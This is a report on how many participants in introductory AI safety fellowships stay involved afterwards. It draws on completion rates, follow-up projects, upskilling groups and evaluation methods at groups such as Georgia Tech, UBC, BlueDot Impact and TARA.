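# Keeping participants involved after introductory AI safety fellowships

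## What are these fellowships, and how many participants stay involved?

An introductory AI safety fellowship is a part-time course in which small groups meet weekly, usually for six to ten weeks, to read about and discuss the risks of advanced AI and the research that might reduce them. Student groups run most of them. Participants are normally unpaid, though they often get dinner. Organizers hope that some participants will go on to help run the group, do research or look for work in the field. Most organizers who have published their results report that only a minority do.

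### The format

Applicants fill in a form, and the organizers sort those they accept into cohorts, small groups that meet at a fixed time each week with one facilitator. The facilitator usually knows the subject better than the others and keeps the discussion going. Georgia Tech's student group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight people in 2024-25, each meeting for ninety minutes a week over six weeks, according to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by two of the group's organizers, Yixiong and Parv. They condensed their syllabus from AI Safety Fundamentals, a course by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online. Many other groups start from the same course, which was originally called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

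Groups differ on when participants do the reading. The *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025), a six-week student course, asked for about an hour of reading at home before each hour of discussion. Other groups have moved the reading into the meeting. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, who founded the student group at the University of British Columbia (UBC), describes two-hour meetings with about an hour of silent reading, an hour of talk, and dinner. In a poll in *AI Safety University Organizing*, which collects the opinions of organizers from 13 groups, nine organizers favored reading in session and two opposed it. Those in favor reasoned that many people skim or skip the texts at home, and that a discussion goes better when everyone has just read the same thing. Reading in session makes the course longer. When the Harvard AI Safety Team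 and MIT AI Alignment adapted the curriculum in 2022, they went from seven meetings of an hour and a half to ten meetings of two hours, which roughly doubled the meeting time.

A good current example is *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a summer course run by MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). It lasted eight weeks, in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants, with no work outside the meetings. After a self-paced primer on machine learning, participants looked at forecasts of AI progress and then at two ways training can go wrong: the developers reward the wrong thing, or the model learns a different goal from the one they intended. Later topics included bioterrorism and cyberwarfare, methods for overseeing AI systems that may not be trustworthy, attempts to understand a model's internal workings, and the law, from liability suits to US export controls on China. The course ended with research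 and careers in the field. AI Safety UCI (2026), the group at the University of California, Irvine, offered nearly the same format that spring and described it to applicants as a first step toward a career in technical research.

### Where the course came from

The course began as an attempt to stop newcomers from leaving. In 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a reading group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. According to EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, keen newcomers came, could not follow the conversation and did not return. Nobody had told them whether they needed to know machine learning. The experienced members were not learning much either, because the level of the discussion depended on who turned up.

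In November 2020 one of the organizers talked this over with the researcher Richard Ngo, who offered to put together a structured curriculum. Ngo and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, tried it out in early 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups, in two cohorts of five. For the next round, that summer, the organizer expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. EA Cambridge accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators. Participants met online for seven weeks, with about two hours of reading a week, and could then spend four more weeks on a project of their own.

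That gave newcomers a way in, but it left open where they should go afterwards. Three programs come up again and again as the next step:

- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month projects, part-time and remote.
- ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine-learning skills for safety work in person in London, with 29 participants in its five-week round of early 2026.
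- MATS (2026) offers a fully funded, 12-week research fellowship with a mentor and a stipend of $6,400 a month.

All three programs turn people away, so finishing an introductory course is far from a guarantee of admission. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reports 6,000 applications for its latest round and expects to accept well over 500 people, or more than one in twelve.

### Finishing the course

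Organizers use "retention" to mean at least three things: finishing the course, staying active in the group afterwards, and later working in the field. The numbers for one are weak evidence about the others. For example, a student who finishes the course, never comes to another meeting and takes a research job two years later counts as retained by the first and third measures but not by the second.

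Course completion is the easiest kind of involvement to count, and technical courses often lose around half their participants before the end. In autumn 2022, Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment enrolled about 130 participants in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organizers wrote up the term. The losses were heavier at MIT than at Harvard. At Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, technical cohorts in 2025-26 ended at about 50% of their starting size and policy cohorts at 85%. The group accepted about 126 people for the technical course over the year and 43 for the policy course, so if all of them started, roughly 100 of 169 were there at the end. Its organizers want five or six people in the room, so they now suggest starting a technical cohort with ten to twelve to allow for dropouts.

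A completion rate also depends heavily on whom the organizers count as having started. AIS Collab Germany, a mostly online program for students and professionals, had 118 applicants in winter 2023, nearly all of whom confirmed their place. Only 63 came to a session and 30 completed the course, which is 48% of those who came and 25% of those who applied. In summer 2024 the program accepted 82 people, 60 came at least once, and 38 completed the course, which is 63% of those who came and 46% of those accepted. AI Safety Collab (2025), a related international program, advertised a 63% completion rate from its earlier rounds when it was recruiting local organizers. That matches the German program's summer 2024 rate among people who came at least once, but the same rate across both German rounds is 55%. The German program grew to 236 active participants in spring 2025, but the completion figure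 for that round is still blank in its report.

The best result for a large technical course is also the oldest, from summer 2021, when about 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions. EA Cambridge suggests that so many people applied partly because many were under lockdown during the pandemic. Lockdown may also have increased attendance.

Some policy courses have kept a larger share of their participants. Besides the 85% at Georgia Tech, the two governance groups at Harvard and MIT went from 15 participants to 14. But these courses are small, and at least one policy program did much worse. Liam Robins, who started a policy group at George Washington University, reports in *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* that 12 students joined his eight-week writing fellowship in spring 2026 and five finished. His fellowship required more work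 than a reading course, since fellows had to research and write a policy memo between meetings. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that policy students are simply more likely to stay.

### Staying active in the group

For what happens after the last session, the most useful figures are a pair of estimates from Georgia Tech. Yixiong and Parv put the share of fellows who become engaged members at under 20%. They also estimate that over 90% of the group's current organizers and engaged members are past fellows. They call the fellowship "high recall and low precision", borrowing two terms that machine-learning researchers use to grade a filter. Precision is the share of what the filter picks out that was worth picking. Recall is the share of everything worth picking that the filter caught. Here the filter is the fellowship and the thing worth picking is an engaged member:

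- precision = engaged fellows ÷ all fellows, under 20%
- recall = engaged members who were fellows ÷ all engaged members, over 90%

Sixteen cohorts of six to eight make 96 to 128 fellows. A fifth of that is about 19 to 26, so the year produced fewer engaged members than that. Suppose the number was 15. With recall above 90%, at most one other engaged member could have come in by another door. (This treats the year as if it stood alone. The real membership includes fellows from earlier years, so the two percentages do not describe exactly the same people.)

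The high recall is weak evidence that the fellowships keep people involved. At Georgia Tech, people could apply for the group's research programs after the six-week fellowship, so it was the normal route to more serious involvement. Organizers quoted in *AI Safety University Organizing* often treat an introductory course as the minimum qualification for membership. Under that rule, nearly every member will be a past fellow whether or not the course helped keep them, because even very keen students would have to take it first.

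The low precision is also hard to interpret, because "fellows" could mean everyone who started or only those who finished. If it means everyone who started, and if the 2024-25 cohorts shrank by half, as the technical ones did a year later, then 48 to 64 people finished, and the ceiling of 19 to 26 engaged members is about 40% of them. Most finishers would still have left, but a good part of the loss would have happened during the course, before a better follow-up program could have helped.

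Other groups have published only partial figures. Robins estimates that about 50 students came to at least one of his group's events and that around a dozen, or about a quarter, came regularly. The 50 include people who came once for a guest speaker. At UBC, Lucy and Josh accepted 32 people for their first term and found one who wanted to facilitate in the second. That figure surely understates how many stayed interested, because facilitating is a lot to ask of someone new to the subject.

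In the year after its estimate of under 20%, the Georgia Tech group accepted more than 150 people into its fellowships. At the end of that year, it counted 50 to 100 active members. If all of them came from that intake, up to two thirds of those accepted would have stayed. But the total probably includes people from earlier years, and "active" is a looser term than "engaged". Groups also set their own criteria for membership. Some accept anyone who has completed the course and asks to join, while MAIA has a separate application that takes about an hour, so an MIT student can finish the course and like it without ever becoming a member.

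The common claim that most fellows disengage is probably right, at least for Georgia Tech, but it rests only on a few organizers' estimates about their own groups. These estimates use different definitions of a member and have no common date for checking. At the end of an academic year, autumn fellows have had months to disengage, while spring fellows have had weeks. AIS Collab Germany recommends a survey three months after the course. If several groups ran one with the same questions, their numbers would at least be comparable.

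### Working in the field

Many organizers care more about whether people end up working on AI safety than about whether they remain members, but the published figures on this are the hardest to use. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. This figure depends on what counts as impactful, and it includes people who would have found such a role anyway. It also leaves out everyone who quit the course. If 60% of starters graduate, for example, 25% of graduates is 15% of starters.

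Kairos found about 80 past participants of its programs who now hold full-time safety jobs. Its staff had an AI agent search for these people, then checked each one by hand, which makes the count more reliable than most. But it can't be used to calculate a rate for introductory courses, because the programs include SPAR and support for people who run student groups, and Kairos doesn't say how many people took part in total.

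Individual groups know their participants better but have fewer of them. Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants from one group who now work in AI safety, and they guess that the group contributed to some of those decisions. Its programs drew about 50 people in its first year. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative lists more than 15 members who found paid fellowships or full-time roles in a year, though "members" includes organizers.

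Participants' career plans are easier to collect than data on their actual careers, but they are weaker evidence of who stays involved. In both German rounds, about 25% of survey respondents said they were interested in a career in the field. Only 18 of 63 people answered the first survey and eight of 60 answered the second, so the second 25% represents two people.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an informal analysis of more than 600 alumni, found that a much higher share, about 80%, now work in the field. Those alumni came from selective research fellowships such as MATS, which choose people who are already well on their way to working in AI safety. Introductory courses are also called fellowships, but they take beginners, so it would be a mistake to expect anything like 80% from them.

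## Why do most fellows stop, and is it a loss?

Organizers tend to give two explanations for why fellows stop after an introductory course. Some think fellows would continue if they had an accessible next step. Others suspect that most fellows were never going to continue, and that the course mainly identifies the few who already wanted to. Groups that accept the first explanation should build a better second program, while those that accept the second should focus on reaching more people. Each explanation could be true of some fellows. People who stop coming seldom explain why, so most of the evidence comes from organizers' impressions and from tracking the people who stayed.

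### No obvious next step

The organizers of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative say they have struggled to get fellows into meaningful research unless those fellows joined the organizing team. They say most fellows don't yet meet the bar for fellowships like MATS, few faculty members work on AI safety, and there is no "obvious next thing" to do. A student who enjoys an introductory economics course can take the intermediate one, but someone who has read about AI safety for six weeks is far from ready for a program as selective as MATS, which made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants in its summer 2026 round.

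In 2022, Mukobi, who drew up the plans for the student group Stanford AI Alignment, noticed the same gap even among committed members of the university's effective altruism group. These members had read enough to think AI was the most pressing problem, but they didn't feel they had the skills or opportunities to do anything about it. That same year, the organizers of Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment concluded that they had focused too much on introductory courses, at the expense of engineering sessions and advanced reading groups for experienced members. They also suspected that MIT's retention was poor because they had started too late in the semester.

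At UBC, Josh hoped that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many students, because students often put little thought into their careers. He was surprised by how few pursued the field, and he guesses at several reasons. Paid jobs in AI safety are scarce and competitive, so they don't feel attainable. UBC has no famous success stories like those of Harvard or Berkeley and no faculty interested in the subject, and Western Canada has no significant AI safety organization. Some students are short of money or have families who expect something else of them.

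The other reasons on Josh's list have little to do with access, so more mentors would not fix them, at least not quickly. He thinks people often need months or years to absorb the arguments about AI risk, and that few ever rearrange their lives around an idea. He also thinks most members weren't convinced enough to study without pay while applying for jobs.

Recruitment may also be part of the reason fellows stopped at UBC. The group first advertised AI safety broadly, including bias, misinformation and deepfakes, and most of its members cared mainly about those present-day problems. It later focused its programs on extreme risks. A student who joined to talk about deepfakes could easily have lost interest then, even if nothing prevented them from continuing.

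Georgia Tech and UBC both offered projects, but few fellows followed through. This counts somewhat against the simplest version of the idea that fellows stop mainly because they have no next step. However, a project is hardly a realistic next step for a fellow who has no mentor or no free time.

### People who were already inclined to stay

Almost everyone at Georgia Tech who has completed a competitive fellowship, or who seems likely to work in AI safety for the long term, expressed an interest early on. Similarly, Lucy, one of the UBC group's founders, got talking about AI at a dance class with a man who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later got into MATS, but it would be hard to argue that the events put him on that path. However, a reader of Georgia Tech's retrospective who now works on AI safety full-time credits the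 group with a substantial part in introducing them to the subject.

A weakness of the Georgia Tech observation is that it starts from the people who stayed. Suppose 40 of 100 fellows show early interest, and the only fellows who stay are 15 of those 40. Then everyone who stayed was interested early, but so were 25 people who left. Early interest may be almost necessary for staying but far from sufficient.

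It may also be hard to detect in an application. Yale's effective altruism group scored applicants to its introductory fellowship, which was not about AI safety, and later compared the scores with how engaged each fellow became. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports no correlation. In some terms, however, the group could compare only people who had scored well, and such a narrow range can hide a real relationship. In fall 2018, it admitted about 15 of the 37 people it interviewed. This is less of a problem for the spring terms, when it interviewed 22 people and admitted most of them.

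UBC tested for a change of mind directly. After the first and last sessions of the first-term course, participants anonymously rated their agreement with a statement that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The scale ran from one (strongly disagree) to five (strongly agree), and Lucy and Josh published the results:

| | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
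| Session 1 | 22 | 3.41 | 3.5 |
| Session 7 | 16 | 3.69 | 3.5 |

The mean rose by 0.28, but six fewer people answered, and losing the less interested ones would raise the mean by itself. Suppose the 16 people who answered the second time were among the original 22 and nobody changed their mind. The first set of answers adds up to 75 and the second to 59, so the six missing people would have contributed 16 points, an average of about 2.7, which is only a little below the midpoint of the scale.

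The median makes it harder to believe that departures alone explain the difference. If all six had answered three or lower, the median of the remaining 16 would have risen to at least four. For departures alone to explain the results with the median still at 3.5, three of the six must have answered four or five and the other three almost entirely ones (for example, three fours, a two and two ones). That is possible, but it seems more likely that some people left and others warmed slightly to the idea. With so few answers, chance could also produce a difference of this size. The survey does not show a large change in career plans, and Josh, who facilitated, didn't notice one either.

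BlueDot Impact has followed a much larger group for longer. It received 450 applications for its 2022 alignment course and made 342 offers. It judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, its staff searched for the alumni online and surveyed them, and counted 123 who were working on AI safety roughly full-time. That is 105 more than at the start and 36% of the 342, although BlueDot published the figure as 37%.

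Of those 105 newcomers to the field, 85 (about four in five) had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. This fits the idea of prior inclination well, but the course may still have helped the 85. Alumni told BlueDot that it got them into useful roles sooner and made them better at the work.

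The 20 are the participants whose direction the course is most likely to have changed. BlueDot compared their original plans with what they did afterwards and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course, though by the end of the article it counts all 20. If "most" means at least 11, the course redirected 11 to 20 people, or 3% to 6% of those who got an offer.

BlueDot was assessing its own course, relied partly on what alumni reported, and had no reliable record of who attended in 2022. It also hasn't published how many of the 342 had planned a career in AI safety beforehand, which is the figure that would most help answer this question. If 170 had, for example, then half of them went on to work in the field, compared with about 13% of the others who weren't already working in it.

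*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of the team responsible for such programs at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of them, takes a more favorable view. It argues that past programs have had large and predictable effects on people who now work on AI safety, citing the team's surveys and many individual conversations. People in the field are well placed to describe what influenced them, but they can't speak for the fellows who left, and they may credit a course with a career move they would have made anyway.

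### The missing comparison group

Separating a course's effect from the inclinations of the people who take it requires knowing what similar people did without it. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) looked for such comparisons at 17 programs, including BlueDot Impact, SPAR, ARENA and MATS, and found that none had published one. None had followed up rejected applicants or committed to a measure of success before a cohort began, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Programs that mentioned their counterfactual effect (the difference between what participants did and what they would have done otherwise) relied on participants' own estimates.

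Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programs, considers MATS one of the more transparent ones. Even so, 30% of surveyed MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. MATS cautions that alumni's opinions about its effect on them are subjective and not a controlled estimate. The audit did not cover individual student groups, but Georgia Tech and UBC don't report comparison groups either.

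As a remedy, Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which uses an admission cutoff as a kind of natural experiment. Programs already score their applicants, and because the scores are imprecise, someone who just made the cutoff is probably much like someone who just missed it. When a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers, many of the ratings later shifted by well over a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had started out as "below average". A program could therefore check, from public profiles, how many people just above and just below the cutoff were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. A jump at the cutoff would be an estimate of the program's effect. Programs would need fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal basis for using their data, but nobody would have to answer a survey.

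But the samples are small. Suppose 12 of 40 people just above the line end up in the field, and 8 of 40 just below it. The estimated effect is ten percentage points, but the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. A study would need nearly 300 people on each side to reliably detect an effect of that size. Thomas-Walters accepts that most programs are too small to do this alone and suggests pooling their data, though the pooled result would provide little information about any single program.

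Other critics doubt that applicants near the cutoff are the right ones to compare. A commenter who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programs, wrote that the top three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. No rejected applicants are comparable to those three, so the method would leave them out. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program might make more difference to those near the cutoff. That's plausible, but neither claim has been tested. Thomas-Walters also conceded that the method is better suited to helping a funder decide whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60 than whether it should exist.

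Ryan Kidd of MATS objected on grounds of urgency, mainly to another commenter's suggestion that MATS assign some places at random. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, and he doesn't want to give scarce mentors weaker fellows for a result that would take 6 to 18 months. This is a reasonable worry about a randomized trial, but it applies much less to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change who was admitted. Kidd added that MATS mostly aims to get people into the field faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a study could also compare how long applicants on either side of the cutoff took to find a first role. The same measure would work for BlueDot's 85.

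Some introductory fellowships reject enough applicants to form a comparison group. In fall 2025, Georgia Tech accepted about 58 of 150 applicants to its technical course. Its organizers describe selection as noisy and believe they missed several great people. In the spring they accepted 68 of 88, leaving only 20 for comparison, some of whom may have been fall applicants trying again.

### When leaving is a loss

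Even if a group knew the effect of its course, that would not settle how many fellows it should keep. Mukobi expected a significant number of Stanford students to drop out of the reading groups, mostly because they would realize they didn't want to work in AI safety, and saw nothing wrong with that. The Stanford group planned to advertise across the whole campus, put nearly everyone who signed up through a reading group, and then promote those who finished, were still interested and seemed promising. It aimed to keep a high percentage of participants only after that point.

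Mukobi roughly calculated that one organizer working ten hours a week could support 16 fellows and five core members, or about one core member for every three fellows. Georgia Tech estimates that under 20% of fellows become engaged members, which is lower, but not drastically so. However, Mukobi's calculation was about organizers' time, and it was made before Stanford AI Alignment had tried the plan. In June 2023, Mukobi noted that the group's first year had gone well, although it had diverged significantly from some of these plans.

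After fellows failed to pursue research on their own, Georgia Tech's organizers questioned whether the problem was worth solving. They suggested that it "may be a feature, not a bug", because anyone who wants to contribute to AI safety will eventually have to act on their own initiative, and a course that leaves people to continue on their own will identify those who can.

But it will also select for people with free time. The same organizers say lack of time was the main reason their fellows' projects went wrong, and a student who works evenings to pay the rent may have plenty of initiative but little free time. Mukobi accepted that some fellows would drop out, but worried about losing promising students who were too busy, got bored, forgot the readings or felt they didn't belong. Georgia Tech's organizers also believe that people need frequent contact before they will consider a new career.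 If so, continued contact would have kept some of the fellows who drift away.

Capable people leave at later stages too. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* observes that when 300 to 500 people apply for each position, organizations turn down many candidates who are about as good as the one they hire. Some of those candidates eventually give up and work elsewhere because they need a job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* similarly argues that people who narrowly miss a fellowship place often get the same letter as other rejected applicants and may leave the field. Josh thinks students recognize early how competitive these openings are, so the low odds may be discouraging beginners too.

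How much the field loses when such a person leaves depends on who would replace them. Thomas-Walters argues that hiring a program's graduate only adds to the field if nobody equally good would have filled the job. The same reasoning applies to departures, and junior researchers currently look fairly replaceable. Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, finds that senior people are scarce and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026 alone, though she warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable. But a field that is short of mentors now has some reason to care about losing beginners who might have become mentors later.

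Whether this is a loss also depends on the group's goals. Before their first term, Lucy and Josh hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety, and to have at least four people working in the field within two years because of the group. Josh was disappointed by the share of members who went further, but about seven former participants now work in the field, so the group may well have met its original targets.

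Courses are also fairly cheap. BlueDot Impact puts the cost of its 2022 course at roughly £440 a student, or about £150,000 if that covers all 342. That comes to about £7,500 per person redirected if the course redirected 20 people, and nearly £14,000 if it redirected 11. At those prices a course can lose most of its participants and still be worth running, provided the people it redirects do useful work. Fellows who wanted to continue and couldn't are still worth helping, because a group has already paid to find and teach them, and helping one of them stay might cost less than recruiting another.

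## Do projects, study groups and reading groups keep fellows involved?

Student groups have mostly offered projects, upskilling groups (study groups that work through technical exercises) or more advanced reading groups to fellows who want to continue after the introductory course. Each has kept a few people involved. Projects and upskilling groups have usually gone badly when people had to do the work in their own time, and better when organizers set fixed hours and expected everyone to turn up. But most of the good results show only that people finished the activity, and organizers have rarely checked who was still involved a few months later.

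### What organizers think

The poll in which most organizers favored reading in session also covered what to offer fellows next. It was the last of three stages. In June, 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities met online, and over the next two months seven groups wrote short retrospectives. In August, about 15 organizers voted on 21 claims and discussed eight of them at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety student groups. The year was almost certainly 2024, because *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a guide that grew out of OASIS 4.0, dates that workshop to early January 2025.

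These are the votes that bear on keeping fellows involved (the organizers counted some votes as halves):

| Claim | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects generally suit people who have finished the introductory course | 7 | 5 |
| Bootcamps like ARENA demand too much of students to be worth running in a student group | 3.5 | 5 |
| Bootcamps should consist of a few long sessions, not shorter weekly ones | 6 | 2 |
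| Newcomers should start with something shorter than a fellowship | 5 | 2 |
| Even introductory fellowships should have hands-on content, such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |

None of these claims drew more than 12 votes, and the vote on projects would have been a tie if one person had switched sides. More organizers rejected than accepted the claim that bootcamps aren't well suited to university groups. That result is easy to misread because the write-up lists the claim as one of its uncertain takeaways.

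Those who wanted a shorter start argued that groups would waste less effort on students who were never going to stay. One version is a course of three to five weeks followed by other activities. Georgia Tech's experience gives this some support. Its group ran a track on evaluating language models at the university's main AI hackathon, and Yixiong and Parv report that about half of the people who submitted a project went on to take the introductory fellowship or become engaged members. However, anyone who finishes a hackathon project has already shown some initiative, and hackathons are a lot of work to organize. A shorter start may also just make people drop out sooner, which would save organizers time but wouldn't keep anyone involved.

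### Projects

BlueDot Impact has the best figures on projects. Its 2024 alignment course ended with a project phase, in which participants had about 20 hours to produce something of their own. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, compares how many did so in successive rounds:

| Round | Participants who submitted a project | Submissions rated high-quality | Participants who submitted high-quality work |
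|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 17% | not given | not given |
| March 2024 | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 50% | 56% | 28% |

Before the June 2024 round, BlueDot made several changes to the project phase:

- Participants stayed in the same cohort instead of moving to a new one.
- They got a template for the proposal and another for the write-up.
- They set themselves goals and reported on their progress at regular check-ins.
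- They had clearer instructions for giving each other feedback.
- They could look at some of the best earlier projects.

Many participants said the main benefit of the project sessions was accountability, including having to set a weekly goal. That makes the check-ins a plausible cause of the improvement, but BlueDot made all these changes at once, and Jones is unsure what made the difference. The larger increase, from 17% to 36%, came before these changes.

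The improvement in June is still fairly impressive because fewer people reached the project phase. Attendance near the end of the taught part fell from 71% in March to 67% in June. If everyone who submitted a project was still attending at that point, the share of remaining participants who submitted one rose from about 51% to 75%.

The rise in quality is less certain. June was the first round for which BlueDot formally recruited judges. It had previously relied on its own staff, some of its facilitators and other contacts, and the new judges may have been more generous. If the share of submissions rated high-quality had stayed at 42%, 21% of participants would have produced high-quality work. So the increase in submissions accounts for about six of the 13 percentage points, and the other seven reflect better work only if the new judges had similar standards to the earlier ones.

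All of these figures measure completion within a course. BlueDot really wants to know whether its graduates do useful work, but Jones acknowledges that this is slow and difficult to measure, and treats submissions as a proxy.

Some participants complained that 20 hours was too short for a substantial project, and many wanted more help when their code didn't work. BlueDot Impact now also runs projects as a separate program, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, which gives people 25 hours to produce a published write-up and a weekly one-hour check-in with about eight peers and an AI safety expert. The sprint is only five hours longer than the earlier projects, and the experts help people refine their ideas but don't teach them to code. Graduates of the related course get priority but have to apply. BlueDot says on its course page, *Technical AI Safety*, that many alumni build their first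 portfolio piece in the sprint.

BlueDot advertises the sprint with examples of good projects rather than a completion rate. In the five-week January 2026 round, one participant tested a method for detecting high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activity. The method's score fell by only about 1% when the conversations were translated into Indonesian, a language it had never been trained on. This is good work for 25 hours, but BlueDot picked it out as outstanding, so it is weak evidence of what a typical participant achieves.

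Some people appear to carry on afterwards. By April 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 77 small grants totaling over $50,000, mostly to course participants and facilitators doing technical safety research. Most of the grants covered computing costs, typically a few hundred dollars, and the sprint was a good source of projects to fund. But the number of grants is small compared with the more than 10,000 people BlueDot has trained since 2022.

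Student groups have had less success. At UBC, Lucy and Josh twice invited participants in the introductory course to do a short project. The first was optional and took place during the mid-term break. A few people expressed interest, but nobody did one. The second was a one-day hackathon in the week before final exams, with no mentors, and two people came. Lucy and Josh blame the timing, and they think they should have made a project compulsory and told applicants so. Their successors plan to add a project to every technical and governance program, with ready-made ideas and clear criteria for success.

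The effective altruism group at Northeastern University's London campus had fellows build up a project in a weekly workbook during its introductory course, which is not about AI safety. The organizers cut the last two weeks of the syllabus to make room for a week of finishing touches and a poster session. They report fewer dropouts than the year before, and one fellow named the project as a favorite part of the course.

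The London group also made many other changes, though. It increased its cohorts from at most six fellows to between six and ten, improved its advertising, and made an effort to get to know every fellow. The organizer who wrote up the results isn't sure the project caused the improvement. About 60 people attended the final event, up from fewer than 20, but this time attendance was compulsory for fellows. The group still listed keeping fellows engaged after the course as something to work on the following term. That may be especially hard on this campus, where about 1,250 of the 2,000 students are first-years visiting from Boston.

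Georgia Tech's projects were more ambitious. In April 2025, the group called for researchers, and more than 30 students responded. Six projects ran that summer, with faculty as mentors and experienced organizers as managers. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues describe six projects (possibly not the same six) in which organizers suggested the ideas, formed the teams and did the mentoring themselves. They expected two to produce publishable work, and both took far longer than planned. They think the setup attracted the wrong people, because it is easy to say yes to a project and slack off later.

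The organizers also asked fellows to pick a mentor from SPAR's list of projects, propose a follow-up to that mentor's work and spend a week or two on it. They offered to help fellows approach outside mentors, but no fellow pursued a project independently afterwards.

Publishable research is much harder to produce than a submitted project, so these results aren't necessarily worse than BlueDot's 50%. Two publishable results from six student teams might be quite good, even if research like this is a slow way to keep people involved.

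A policy project at Georgia Tech went better. The group chose about 12 members to write responses to two US government requests for public comment on AI strategy. They had around three weeks and reported some panicked meetings. The project brought in public policy students and faculty for the first time and became a permanent working group on governance. This is only one case, but the project had a firm deadline, a clear end and a real recipient, all of which student research usually lacks.

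Organizers elsewhere disagree about whether beginners should do research. In a comment on Georgia Tech's 2024-25 retrospective, a member of the University of Chicago's group writes that experienced organizers have worked well as research managers there, with outside mentors giving only a little time. The commenter considers a first research experience one of the most valuable things a group can offer. Georgia Tech's organizers replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who volunteer for research with them have had no exposure to research. If that is typical, research projects mostly attract students who were already finding their way into research, and the projects' results may not apply to the average fellow.

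In autumn 2022, Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment matched 20 students with research mentors, but the program started in late October and most of the students didn't do much research. Most full members were too busy to take part. In advice to a peer at another university, one of the Harvard and MIT organizers recommended that groups without experienced mentors teach machine-learning skills instead. The organizer argued that students rarely get much out of projects they invent themselves, and that a frustrating project might put them off AI safety altogether. The organizer thought teaching skills was almost as valuable and much easier to do well.

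### Upskilling groups

Georgia Tech's results suggest that upskilling is not easy to do well. Its first upskilling groups began in late March 2025 with eight people, most of whom planned to become full-time AI safety researchers, and used ARENA's public course materials. Online attendance was a constant problem, so the organizers planned to meet in person the next semester, with food and bubble tea. By the 2025-26 retrospective, about 40 people had taken part and only two still worked with the group. Khire and colleagues closed the program. Participants had mostly held each other accountable and could ask for mentoring, but the organizers concluded that such a demanding curriculum needs much more contact.

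At UBC, by contrast, few people left the program while it ran, although other groups had warned Lucy and Josh to expect a sharp fall in attendance. The ARENA-based program accepted 15 of 26 applicants and met on Thursdays from 5 to 9 pm for seven weeks, with dinner. Justice, the computer science PhD student who taught it, attributes the good retention mostly to luck and thinks the food was probably the most important thing the organizers did. Participants could arrive late or leave early, and they had one room for questions and another for quiet work. They worked mainly on their own and paired up when two of them were stuck on the same problem, which may have made them feel more invested in the material.

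The weakness of UBC's program was its slow pace. Participants got only halfway through Chapter 0, which covers the basics of neural networks. Justice believes that other student groups got halfway through Chapter 1 on average, but those groups met for eight hours a week instead of four. Letting people come and go may have helped attendance but slowed progress. Justice also blames the time slot, because students arrived tired from a day of lectures. Justice would rather have run the program for eight hours on a Saturday or Sunday.

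A program in Australia shows that people will attend all-day sessions under the right conditions. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays in 2025, from 9:30 am to 5 pm, and used ARENA's materials. Of its 21 participants, 19 completed it, which meant attending at least ten sessions and presenting a project. This is a far higher project completion rate than BlueDot's. On average, those who finished estimated that they would have had a 42% chance of completing the curriculum alone. These estimates are guesses, but they suggest that the fixed sessions helped.

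TARA is hard for a student group to copy. It had 46 applicants, including working software engineers, and employed a teaching assistant. Each participant paid a A$150 deposit and got A$165 back for completing the program. Even with free venues and volunteer organizers, it cost about A$900 a person. Someone who has applied for a 14-week program and paid a deposit is also much more committed than a typical fellow.

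TARA and UBC both gave participants a place to meet and someone to ask for help, while Georgia Tech left most of the organizing to the participants. Beginners often skip technical work when nobody is there to help. An organizer at the University of Buenos Aires found that most people in an introductory course did the reading beforehand but almost nobody did the exercises. Organizers in the 13-group survey had similar doubts about take-home coding, and thought a group should run an ARENA-style program only if one of its organizers could help people debug their code.

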